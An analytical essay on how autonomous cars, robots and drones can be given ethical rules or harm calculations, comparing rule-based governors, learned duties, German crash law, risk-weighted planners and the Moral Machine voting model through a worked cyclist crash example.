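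The agent chooses between plans using an ethical policy, which has two parts. One is a finite set of principles, each describing something that it would be unethical to cause or allow. The other is a ranking of all the principles by seriousness, with ties allowed. The agent favours plans that break fewer and less serious principles.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as the most serious breach, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

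| Landing site | Principle broken |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | do not harm people |

The aircraft lands in the empty field if it can. If it can't, it comes down on the road or the power lines, and it lands among people only if there is nowhere else.

This is sensible, but the policy can't distinguish the road from the power lines, even though one might be far more dangerous than the other, because it treats a principle as either broken or not, however small or large the harm. In the cyclist example, if risking injury counts as a breach, as risking damage does for the aircraft, all three of the car's options break "do not harm people" and tie on the principle that matters most.

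Adding a principle against endangering new people would break the tie. Option A would then violate one of the two principles, and B and C would violate both. The car would therefore brake in its lane again, whichever principle ranks higher.

Another way to break ties is to compare degrees of harm. Dennis and Fisher also describe a robot that works near a human in a room with dangerous objects and uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code of ethics. Under the law against letting humans come to harm, the robot prefers whichever task keeps the human further from danger. If the car made a similar comparison, it would account for the cyclist's much lower risk under B and C. But it would also need to predict injuries and decide how far a benefit to one person can make up for a danger to another.

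### Duties learned from ethicists

Dennis and colleagues assume that somebody can write down the order of seriousness. The Andersons, whose approach Sparrow criticised, tried to have a machine learn something like it from examples. They started with a set of duties that can conflict, such as benefiting a patient and respecting her autonomy. Each duty counts, but a weightier one can override it. Philosophers call these prima facie duties.

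*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. Each training case compares two actions and records which is more ethical. Whole numbers show how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for a general rule that reproduces the verdicts.

Nallur gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. With some invented scores, the case might look like this:

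| Action | Benefit to patient | Avoiding harm | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Try again to persuade him | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Trying again scores 3 points higher on benefit and on avoiding harm, and 2 points lower on autonomy. The accepted verdict is to try again, partly because the patient may not foresee the consequences of refusing, which would make his refusal less than fully autonomous. Any rule the machine learns must therefore let gains of this size outweigh that loss. Each new verdict eliminates more candidate rules. For example, if the ethicists also say that a nurse should accept a well-informed refusal of a treatment with a small benefit, the rule can't let every medical gain outweigh autonomy.

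Learning a rule from cases is attractive because ethicists may agree about cases even when they can't agree on a formula. But people still have to turn each case into numbers, and much of the moral judgement is in the scoring. Someone must decide, for example, whether a patient's autonomy is at −1 or −2 when a nurse asks him for the third time, and the learned rule can't correct a bad score.

The medical program only gave advice, which the nurse could ignore. Nallur reports that nobody tested it in use, so there is no evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. The program also had the advantage that the patient could wait while the nurse tried again.

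### Germany's crash rules

Most of these rules come from researchers' prototypes, but Germany imposes some on carmakers. German lawyers were already considering unavoidable crashes in 1915, when the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could no longer stop but could still steer, and would kill somebody whichever way he went. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for swerving and answered "certainly not". His answer is of limited use to an engineer, because a court can excuse a driver for what he did in a moment of panic, but an engineer has to decide in advance what thousands of cars will do.

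An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry took up that question and published 20 guidelines in 2017. According to Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars*, the guidelines give first priority to protecting human life, and a car's software "must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property" if that prevents injury to people. IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans* reports that the commission also prohibited choosing between people by personal features such as age and physical condition. The commission forbade setting one victim off against another, but allowed that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable.

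Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Under section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering human lives, it may not give some lives more weight than others because of personal features. The government's January 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), would amend section 1e(1) to recognise EU type approval but leave section 1e(2) unchanged.

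One argument for the ban on using personal features comes from the German constitution. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, relates the ban to human dignity, which forbids treating a person as a mere means or as replaceable, and to the equal worth of all people. If the law let algorithms decide who lives and who dies, people could take this as official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

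A simple way to program the ban on weighing people by age is to have the car never estimate anyone's age. But the same fall may injure an 80-year-old far more badly than a 20-year-old, so the car will underestimate the danger to the older person. If it does use age to predict injuries, it will tend to steer towards the younger person. It is hard to say whether such a prediction amounts to weighing people by age, and the answer could change where the car goes.

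A strict rule of putting human life first would require a car to drive through a shop window to reduce a pedestrian's risk of death by one in a million. People don't drive this way, so any practical version of the rule needs a cut-off, much like the rule in the cyclist example.

The act gives little help in the cyclist case. All three options endanger people, none involves choosing by personal features, and the act doesn't clearly rule out any of them. The commission also had a rule that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, but the act leaves it out. This rule would narrow the choice, because it fairly clearly protects the pedestrian and so counts against C. It is less clear that it protects the oncoming driver, who is also taking part in traffic.

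### When every option is forbidden

A filter can remove every option. When this happens, Arkin's governor holds fire, the drone returns to its mission, and the governor reports which rule prevented the shot so that a human or the planning software can try something else. This works as long as not firing is acceptable, which it usually is for a drone hunting convoys. It is much less acceptable for a gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. The car has no equivalent of holding fire. A rule against endangering anybody would remove A, B and C, and the car would still be moving towards the cyclist.

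The agent that Dennis and colleagues describe in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) can always choose a plan. It carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only when it has no ethical one, and then it chooses the least unethical. This is clearly better than being unable to act, but it changes what the guarantee means. The designers can no longer promise that each choice will be permissible, only that it will be the best available according to their own ranking of how serious different violations are. The value of that promise depends on how good the ranking is.

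The Andersons' duties avoid the problem because none of them is absolute. An option may violate any number of duties and still be better than the alternative. The drawback is that any duty can be outweighed, including the duty not to harm an innocent person, if the machine learns a rule from its examples that permits this.

The German commission disagreed, holding that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. That may well be true, but engineers still have to decide what the car will do. The act prohibits them from using certain personal characteristics to choose between two people in danger, but it does not specify which way the car should steer.

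*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking a system against ethical requirements throughout its development. Its method resolves conflicts between rules using a configurable order of priority and provides an explanation of each resolution. These explanations would help investigators, but a configurable order leaves the moral question to whoever configures it. If a car's owner set the order, a cyclist on a public road would have some reason to object.

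### Exceptions nobody thought of

Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents from a fire. They and their colleagues had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. The doctrine permits such an action only if nobody intends the bad result, that result is not the means of achieving the good one, and the good outweighs the bad.

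In the example, it is dark and the house is on fire. The house can turn on the lights, tell everyone to leave, do both or do neither. Having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and people's safety scores +10. Doing both scores 9 and is obviously the right choice. But the residents need the lights on to see their way out. The principle forbids the evacuation because the lights count as a bad result and are also the means of escape.

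The other options also fail the principle, which requires a total above zero. Turning on the lights alone scores −1, while telling people to leave in the dark and doing nothing each score 0. On these figures, a minor electricity cost leaves the house with no permissible option during a fire.

Every rule in the example looks harmless, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved the whole set without noticing the problem. They take this as a reason not to rely on approval from the people whose values the machine is meant to follow. The designers couldn't agree on a solution at first. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of having the lights on. It would then be a side effect of the evacuation instead of a means to it, and the house could act.

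This repair gets the right answer, but it's a little worrying that it works by redrawing a diagram. If adding a box can turn a forbidden means into an acceptable side effect, a modeller could do the same for a harm that matters. For example, someone modelling a weapon might separate "the bomb explodes" from "the bomb kills the taxi driver".

Nallur thinks that any machine with rules fixed in advance will run into this trouble, much as Véliz did with her rule against making people cry. He raises a similar objection to the aircraft, claiming that its design assumes a single foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The claim about plans seems mistaken, because the aircraft compares several landing sites, but the claim about context is fair. A policy written for emergency landings might be wrong for an aircraft carrying medicine to a disaster area, where damaging the aircraft could lead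 to deaths.

Recent work tries to make rules more sensitive to time and context. *Formal Raising* describes a system by Priya and Rao that combines temporal logic, which deals with what happens over time, with deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. An engineer could use such a logic to forbid a car to cross the centre line and to require it, if it does cross, to return as soon as it safely can. Ghosh and Smith also use deontic logic, in an approach that allows for changes in the environment, and demonstrate it on a drone. These logics can express more exceptions, but somebody still has to think of the exceptions. Priya and Rao tested their system on loan decisions and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, neither of which involves a split-second choice.

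### Words that sensors can't apply

Even a perfect set of rules depends on the descriptions that the rule layer receives. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn a continuous stream of sensor readings into the yes-or-no statements that rules need, and that a machine can usually apply only one fixed, simplified reading of an ethical term. One such term is "combatant". A soldier who surrenders is no longer a legitimate target, and Arkin's governor has an instruction to stop treating him as a combatant and call friendly forces to take him prisoner. But it can follow this instruction only if the perception software detects the surrender, and a frightened man may not raise his hands in the way the software is designed to recognise.

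Arkin acknowledged that his design assumes accurate identification of targets, which he thought would eventually be possible. The required accuracy is higher than it may seem. Suppose the software correctly labels 95 per cent of combatants and mislabels 5 per cent of civilians as combatants. In a village with 20 combatants and 380 civilians, it will on average label 19 people from each group as combatants. If the governor treats each label as 95 per cent certain, it will apply its rule against attacking civilians correctly every time and still pass all 38 people as properly identified, although half of them are civilians.

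Dennis and colleagues claim only that their agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". The same limit applies to newer designs of this type. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends rational agents for dangerous places partly because engineers can check their decisions. One example it gives is checking that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor could meet that requirement without reaching the goal.

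In the cyclist example, the rule against endangering new people and the German priority for human life protect the cyclist only if the car classifies the cyclist as a person. If its sensors identify a bin bag instead, the car may not even brake. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the car treat anything that might be a person as one, but it will then also brake hard for some real bin bags, which the driver behind may not expect.

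## Predicting harm and weighing it

The rule against endangering new people doesn't account for how much danger the cyclist is already in. To account for that, a machine has to predict how much harm each action would do and compare the predictions. Researchers have tried this with small laboratory robots that simulate the next few seconds, and with planning software that quantifies the danger to each road user.

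### Robots that simulate before they act

The laboratory robots use a consequence engine, a module that simulates the result of each possible action and passes scores to the part of the robot that selects actions. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) introduces it with an imaginary scene in which a woman is walking towards a hole and a nearby robot has four possible actions. For each action, the engine predicts what will happen to the robot and the woman, and scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

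| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | she falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into her |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | she falls into the hole |

A short piece of logic then compares the scores. If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for her. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole, which a simple rule against colliding with people would have forbidden. As its builders explain in Robohub, the engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller and blocks the actions that score badly, rather than steering the robot itself.

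Winfield and colleagues tried the idea on small robots called e-pucks. One robot was the rescuer, and a second stood in for the human and headed for a virtual hole 60 cm square that it could not detect. The second robot turned aside for obstacles, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 actions up to ten seconds ahead, assuming the other robot would keep going in a straight line.

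On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was in danger, the rescuer saved it in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of those runs. Then the researchers sent two robots towards the hole at once, from the same distance. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent, which works out at both robots in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14.

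In one of the failed runs, the engine detected the danger to both robots but had no basis for choosing between them. The rescuer tried to save both, reached neither, and then turned round and continued to its own goal. The successes depended a lot on noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier, and the rescuer went to that robot. With perfectly matched starts, it would presumably have failed more often.

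The engine failed to rescue either robot in 14 runs because it made a fresh decision every half second and had no way of sticking to the previous one. Its values were hardly at fault, since any sensible ethical theory prefers one rescue to none. Choosing a robot by coin toss at the start would probably have saved one in most of those runs. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. That concern makes sense for a rule that would favour some kinds of victim over others, but it's hard to see why anyone would object to a coin toss.

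The rescuer robot also had to perceive little for itself in the laboratory. Tracking cameras supplied every robot's position, and the researchers had programmed in the hole. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out in *Machine Ethics* that outside the laboratory a robot must perceive that someone is at risk and what kind of risk it is, which can depend on how frail the person is or whether a nurse is present. They also quote a moral philosopher on the 2014 robots, who would grant that such a robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", since consequences matter on any plausible moral theory, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

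In the 2014 robots, the engine added up weighted scores for danger and for progress towards the goal. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* replaced the sum with a strict order of priority. The engine first keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then narrows these down to the ones that are best for the robot. No benefit to the robot can now outweigh an injury to a person. But the robot also can't move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction, even though many people would find that acceptable. The paper lists two other weaknesses. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it might lead the robot into a position where every further action is bad, and it treats a given outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

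*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) applied the idea to humanoid robots and simulated far fewer options. The rescuer used the direction of the other robot's gaze to predict where that robot, a stand-in for a human, was going. It then compared at most five destinations for itself: two fixed locations and three points on the other robot's expected path. The engine now also took account of orders. If an action would leave the stand-in safe enough, the action's score depended on the rescuer's own safety and on whether the rescuer was obeying. Otherwise, only the stand-in's safety counted.

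In four short experiments, the rescuer avoided a dangerous spot when nobody was at risk, went there when ordered to, blocked the other robot from reaching it, and put off obeying an order until it had done so. The engine switched to a new action only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2, which stopped the robot from changing course over trivial differences. This margin might have prevented the wavering seen in 2014, but Vanderelst and Winfield didn't test that, because they used only one stand-in human. Taken literally, the margin could make the wavering worse, because two equally urgent rescues would have equal scores and neither would exceed the other by 0.2.

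### Turning a crash into numbers

A car needs finer scores than 0, 4 and 10. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed what he called a primitive formula. For each path that the car could take, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected severity of a path = Σ s(x) × P(x | path)

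Here x is an outcome, s(x) is its severity and P(x | path) is its probability if the car takes that path. The car picks the path with the lowest sum.

In Goodall's example, a driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge (a severe crash for the car alone), hit the bus head-on (a moderate crash for both) or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past works only if the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely. Otherwise both vehicles crash severely.

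Suppose an engineer scores the severity of these three crashes at 7, 6 and 10, and gives the bus a 20 per cent chance of swinging back. The expected severities are 7 for leaving the bridge, 6 for the head-on crash and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for squeezing past, so the car hits the bus. If the bus is full and the engineer doubles the severity of both crashes that involve it, the figures become 7, 12 and 16, and the car drives off the bridge with its occupant. Goodall thought that estimating the probabilities was the harder technical problem and that scoring the severities was the harder moral one.

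Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this kind of calculation into working software and published the code. Their planner repeats four steps as the car moves:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the car may use it only if nothing better is available.
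3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

The risk to road user *i* is Rᵢ = pᵢ × Hᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of a collision and Hᵢ is the resulting harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). Harm depends largely on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed, which depends on mass. If vehicle A collides with vehicle B, A's change in speed is the speed at which they meet multiplied by B's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist at 50 km/h, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg, her speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3 km/h. Separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without that protection, fitted to US crash records, convert this change into a value of H. The model ignores age, gender and damage to property.

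The planner then combines the risks into one cost:

cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average gap + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

- The average risk is the sum of everybody's Rᵢ divided by the number of road users.
- The average gap is the difference in risk between two road users, averaged over all pairs. It makes the planner spread risk more equally.
- The greatest harm is the largest Hᵢ on the path, however improbable the collision. It is there to protect the worst-off, and the exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces it because such collisions are usually unlikely.
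- The responsibility discount takes off a share rᵢ of the risk of anyone who is responsible for the danger. This share is always below 1, so nobody's safety drops out of the calculation entirely.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each principle counts. In normal driving, the planner also adds costs for discomfort and delay, but it leaves these out when no fully valid path remains.

### The cyclist by numbers

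The cyclist example is easy to solve if each person's risk is defined as their chance of serious injury. With only one grade of injury, all three options tie on greatest harm, so the table uses the largest individual risk to represent the worst-off. It also includes the occupant's risk, which a car designed to protect only its occupant would minimise.

| Measure | A: brake in lane | B: oncoming lane | C: pavement | Lowest |
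|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.32 | C |
| Average gap between two people | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 | B |
| Largest risk to one person | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | B |
| Occupant's risk | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | A |

So a car that minimises total risk mounts the pavement, and a car that protects the worst-off or equalises risk swerves into the oncoming lane. A selfish car brakes, as does the car with the rule against endangering new people. All of these cars use the same facts and differ only in how they act on them, so no measurement of the road could settle which of them is right.

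If the same emergency happened 1,000 times, C would cause about 320 serious injuries, compared with 350 under B and 410 under A. But about 250 of the 320 would be to pedestrians hit by a car that drove onto the pavement where they were walking. Under B, no group would suffer more than 150 injuries. A designer who chooses C over B must think that avoiding 30 injuries overall justifies 250 more injuries to pedestrians.

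Combining the measures still leaves a choice, because somebody has to set the weights. If the average gap gets more than about a fifth of the weight given to average risk, the car switches from C to B. Responsibility makes even more difference. If the cyclist fell through her own carelessness and the designers discount her risk by 30 per cent, the totals become 0.29 for A, 0.335 for B and 0.305 for C, and the car brakes in its lane. But Geisslinger and colleagues also assign a small responsibility to motor vehicles, because their mass and speed create danger on the road. If the two people in cars instead have a discount of 15 per cent and the cyclist has none, the totals are about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.32, and the car swerves into the oncoming lane.

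The car is unlikely to know whether she was careless or hit a pothole. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs morally from one who is running for his life.

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) share Sparrow's view that machines do not make ethical decisions, but they think a machine can still be "minimally-harming" if people build suitable restrictions into it. They treat every road user as having a claim to safety. In ordinary driving the car can satisfy all the claims at once, but in an emergency it may have to give some of them priority, for example by always favouring the most vulnerable road user. If the cyclist and the pedestrian each counted double because they are more vulnerable, the totals would be 0.81 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.62 for C, and the car would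 choose B. Another example, putting child pedestrians ahead of passengers, seems hard to reconcile with Germany's ban on weighing people by age.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight, the selfish one minimised only its own car's risk, and the standard one ignored risk. The researchers left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

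Since most risks were close to zero, the comparison covered only the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner kept the risk to its own car about as low as the selfish planner did, and made the risks to other people much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. It did this by shifting some risk from them to the car, which lowered their risk by more than it raised the car's. They still faced higher risks than the car because a collision hurts them more.

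This result is encouraging, but the comparison measures risk with the same kind of estimate that the planner minimises. The harm in the simulated accidents is a better test, and the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but errors in the risk model are a problem for the whole approach, because a car on a real road also has to rely on such a model.

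*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually treat risk as potential harm to the automated car. It proposes a planner that makes the choice of viewpoint explicit and can switch between the perspectives of all road users. In the cyclist example, A is best for the occupant, B and C are equally good for the cyclist, and A and B are equally good for the pedestrian. An engineer could use such a planner to see who gains and loses when the car changes its behaviour, but would still have to choose a perspective, or a way of combining them, before selling the car.

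### When a small error changes the answer

If a car that minimised total risk estimated the pedestrian's risk under C at 0.29 instead of 0.25, the total for C would rise to 0.36, and the car would swerve into the oncoming lane instead. The two options have equal totals when the pedestrian's risk is 0.28. No real car could reliably tell 0.25 from 0.29, especially when the pedestrian might step back at the last moment.

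The same method is sensitive to errors in the cyclist's estimated risk. If her risk under A were 0.30 instead of 0.40, braking would have the lowest total. Protecting the worst-off is less sensitive here, since the pedestrian's risk would have to fall below 0.15 before C replaced B. It isn't always less sensitive, because it depends entirely on the estimate for whoever is most at risk.

A calculation does have one advantage over a rule that needs a yes-or-no label. Suppose the car isn't sure whether the shape ahead is a cyclist or a bin bag. It can multiply her risk under each option by the probability, *q*, that she is there at all:

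- A: 0.40*q* + 0.01
- B: 0.05*q* + 0.30
- C: 0.05*q* + 0.27

C has a lower total than A only if *q* is above about 0.74. A car that minimises total risk will therefore brake if it estimates a 70 per cent chance that an object is a cyclist, but mount the pavement if it estimates an 80 per cent chance. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty if about 80 per cent of the objects rated "80 per cent likely to be a cyclist" are in fact cyclists. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues tested accounts only for uncertainty about where other road users will go, not for the possibility that a person has been misclassified as a bag.

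The car could reduce the damage from such errors by treating nearly equal totals as a tie and using another principle to choose between them. B's total is only 0.03 above C's, well within any realistic margin of error, so the car could choose B because it protects the worst-off. Someone would still have to decide how close two totals must be to count as a tie.

### How much risk to accept for other people

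A car that accepted no risk would never move. Goodall notes that a car following Asimov's laws might not leave the driveway, because it may not allow anyone to come to harm. Roboticists use the term "freezing robot" for a robot that stops because every path looks too dangerous.

The planner Geisslinger and colleagues built therefore accepts some risk, up to the maximum acceptable risk. This ceiling matters most before a crisis begins. For example, it can keep a car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be dangerous. In the cyclist example, a ceiling of 0.20 for any one person would leave only B. A ceiling of 0.10 would rule out all three options, and the car would go back to comparing their costs. Speed limits already set such a ceiling implicitly, but Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a figure. They think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

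A ceiling does not settle how to choose between a safe option and a gamble with a better average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, observes that designers usually aim for risk-neutral machines, which maximise the expected value of whatever goal their designers set. She gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses the second accident, because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 rather than 1. It would do so even if the chance of success were only 34 per cent.

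Thoma expects many people would save the one person for certain, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She has no survey to support the prediction, but the 34 per cent version is fairly persuasive. In her second example, a car that stays in its lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, while a car that changes lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths (0.002 instead of 0.003), but she thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people.

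The odds are different for someone who decides for a whole fleet. If the rescue centre faces the same choice 100 times, always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the risky option saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Over 100,000 lane choices, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Thoma concludes that risk aversion may be reasonable for a machine that acts for its individual user, but is hard to defend in one that acts for the designer or regulator, who controls thousands of such choices at once.

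If machines copy the caution of individual users, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they choose what saves the most people on average across the fleet, they will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for sure, and the user who has to live with the memory would never have agreed to the gamble. Letting owners set their own car's attitude to risk would respect reasonable disagreement. But Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that such ethical settings could leave everyone worse off, because each owner might choose a selfish setting even if all would prefer that every car be altruistic.

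The argument from the fleet seems strong for cars, since a manufacturer decides thousands of cases in advance. But Thoma's figures depend on the probabilities being correct and the cases being independent. Cars that run the same software may share its mistakes. If the software underestimates the danger of changing lanes, every car in the fleet will make the same error, and repeating it will make the losses more certain instead of averaging them out.

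The fleet's averages also don't determine who should bear the risk. Thoma notes that if harm to one of two people is unavoidable and equally bad either way, the expected value is the same whether the system picks one victim outright or tosses a coin, although the coin seems fairer. She sets this problem aside to concentrate on attitudes to risk, but the cyclist example involves both. A head-on collision in the oncoming lane may well injure both drivers together, so B could carry nearly a 15 per cent chance of two serious injuries, compared with about 2 per cent under C if the injuries there are independent. A cautious designer might therefore reject B, if the priority is to avoid crashes with several victims, or choose it, if the priority is to avoid putting a large risk on one person.

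### Grave risks without usable probabilities

All these methods need probabilities, and sometimes nobody has any worth using. De Luca-Baratta, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Social Robots, and the Mitigation of Risk*, calls such cases "inscrutable grave risk scenarios" if at least one possible outcome is very bad. He imagines a man on the roof of an abandoned building on a dark, foggy night, deciding whether to throw a brick over the edge. The man can't work out the chance of hitting someone, but he knows it is zero if he keeps hold of the brick. De Luca-Baratta argues that ordinary consequentialism offers no useful guidance in cases like this, at least when they are too unfamiliar for any rule of thumb. He proposes "risk consequentialism", under which people should minimise the risk of the outcomes that they know would be gravely harmful.

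This works for the brick because one option is safe. It is much less helpful when every option might be disastrous, since minimising a risk requires some idea of which option makes it smaller. De Luca-Baratta's main example has this difficulty. Designers could program cars to save the most lives in a crash, or to protect their passengers above all else. The first policy looks better, but if it puts buyers off, people may go on driving themselves and more of them may die. He thinks nobody knows which policy would lead to more deaths, and the advice to minimise grave risk doesn't help designers find out. Market research might help, which suggests that the case is less inscrutable than he claims.

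Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The greatest-harm term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner works in much the same way. In the cyclist example, the worst outcome of braking is two serious injuries, to the cyclist and the occupant, while each swerve could injure three people. A car following this rule would brake, even if braking was almost certain to hurt the cyclist and the chance of a third injury from swerving was one in a million.

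A car will usually have rough probabilities rather than none. Suppose it can only estimate the cyclist's risk under A as between 0.2 and 0.6, and the pedestrian's risk under C as between 0.1 and 0.5, while the other figures are reliable. The total risk is then between 0.21 and 0.61 for A, 0.35 for B, and between 0.17 and 0.57 for C. A car that picks the option with the lowest worst-case total chooses B and swerves into the oncoming lane. If the pedestrian's true risk was only 0.1, the car's caution has led it to take about twice the total risk of mounting the pavement (C).

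## Judgement learned from people

Every calculation in the cyclist example depends on weights, which somebody can choose directly or engineers can infer from people's verdicts on particular cases. Engineers collect the verdicts, fit a model that reproduces them, and apply the model to cases nobody has judged. The Andersons did this on a small scale with ethicists' verdicts, and later projects used millions of answers from the public.

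Suppose a survey finds that people count danger to someone who was safe until the car swerved *k* times as heavily as danger to the cyclist or the car's occupant. The weighted totals are then:

- A (brake in lane): 0.41
- B (oncoming lane): 0.20 + 0.15*k*
- C (pavement): 0.07 + 0.25*k*

The car mounts the pavement if *k* is below 1.3, swerves into the oncoming lane if *k* is between 1.3 and 1.4, and brakes if *k* is above 1.4. No sensor can measure *k*, but a survey can estimate it. If the true figure were around 1.35, the estimate would have to be very precise. People who agree that bystanders deserve extra protection may also disagree a lot about how much.

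### The Moral Machine and its voters

The Moral Machine was a website on which researchers at MIT collected people's judgements about what driverless cars should do. In each session, a visitor judged 13 scenes in which a car with failed brakes had to kill one of two groups. In one scene, the car could hit pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or sacrifice its passengers, including an elderly man and a girl. The site used 20 types of victim and varied how many of each type were in a scene, whether they were inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

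Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned these answers into a system that could choose for the car. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask voters to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Average all the models into one.
4. In an emergency, use the averaged model to work out which of the available outcomes the voters would choose.

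They meant the car to use the fourth step only when it had no technical way of avoiding the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

The model of a voter is a list of 23 weights, β, one for each feature of an outcome. An outcome with features *x* gets the score β·*x*, plus some random noise because people don't always answer consistently. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

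P(*x* preferred to *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The software picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

For example, suppose a voter's weights are −1 for each adult killed and −1.5 for each child. Killing two adults scores −2 and killing one child scores −1.5, so the model gives a probability of Φ(0.5), or about 69 per cent, that she would have the car kill the child. A second voter has the same weights. A third has −1 for each adult but −4 for each child, so the model gives a probability of about 98 per cent that he would save the child. The average weight for a child is about −2.33, so a car using the averaged model would kill the two adults, even though two of the three voters lean towards killing the child. In effect, someone with a strong and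 consistent preference gets more than one vote. That seems reasonable if the preference comes from careful thought, but averaging gives the same extra influence to a consistent prejudice.

Engineers average the models because a car can't consult over a million of them in a split second. The car then only has to score each outcome with one set of weights and pick the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, if preferences follow their model, that outcome would be a winner under all the common voting rules. They also proved, for two of those rules, that removing an option the car would have rejected never changes its choice.

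The averaged model was compared with a simulated vote among the individual models to see how much the averaging loses. In 3,000 test cases, the two picked the same winner 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This agreement is impressive, but it is only between models. It doesn't show that the individual models predict what real visitors would choose, let alone that the choices are right.

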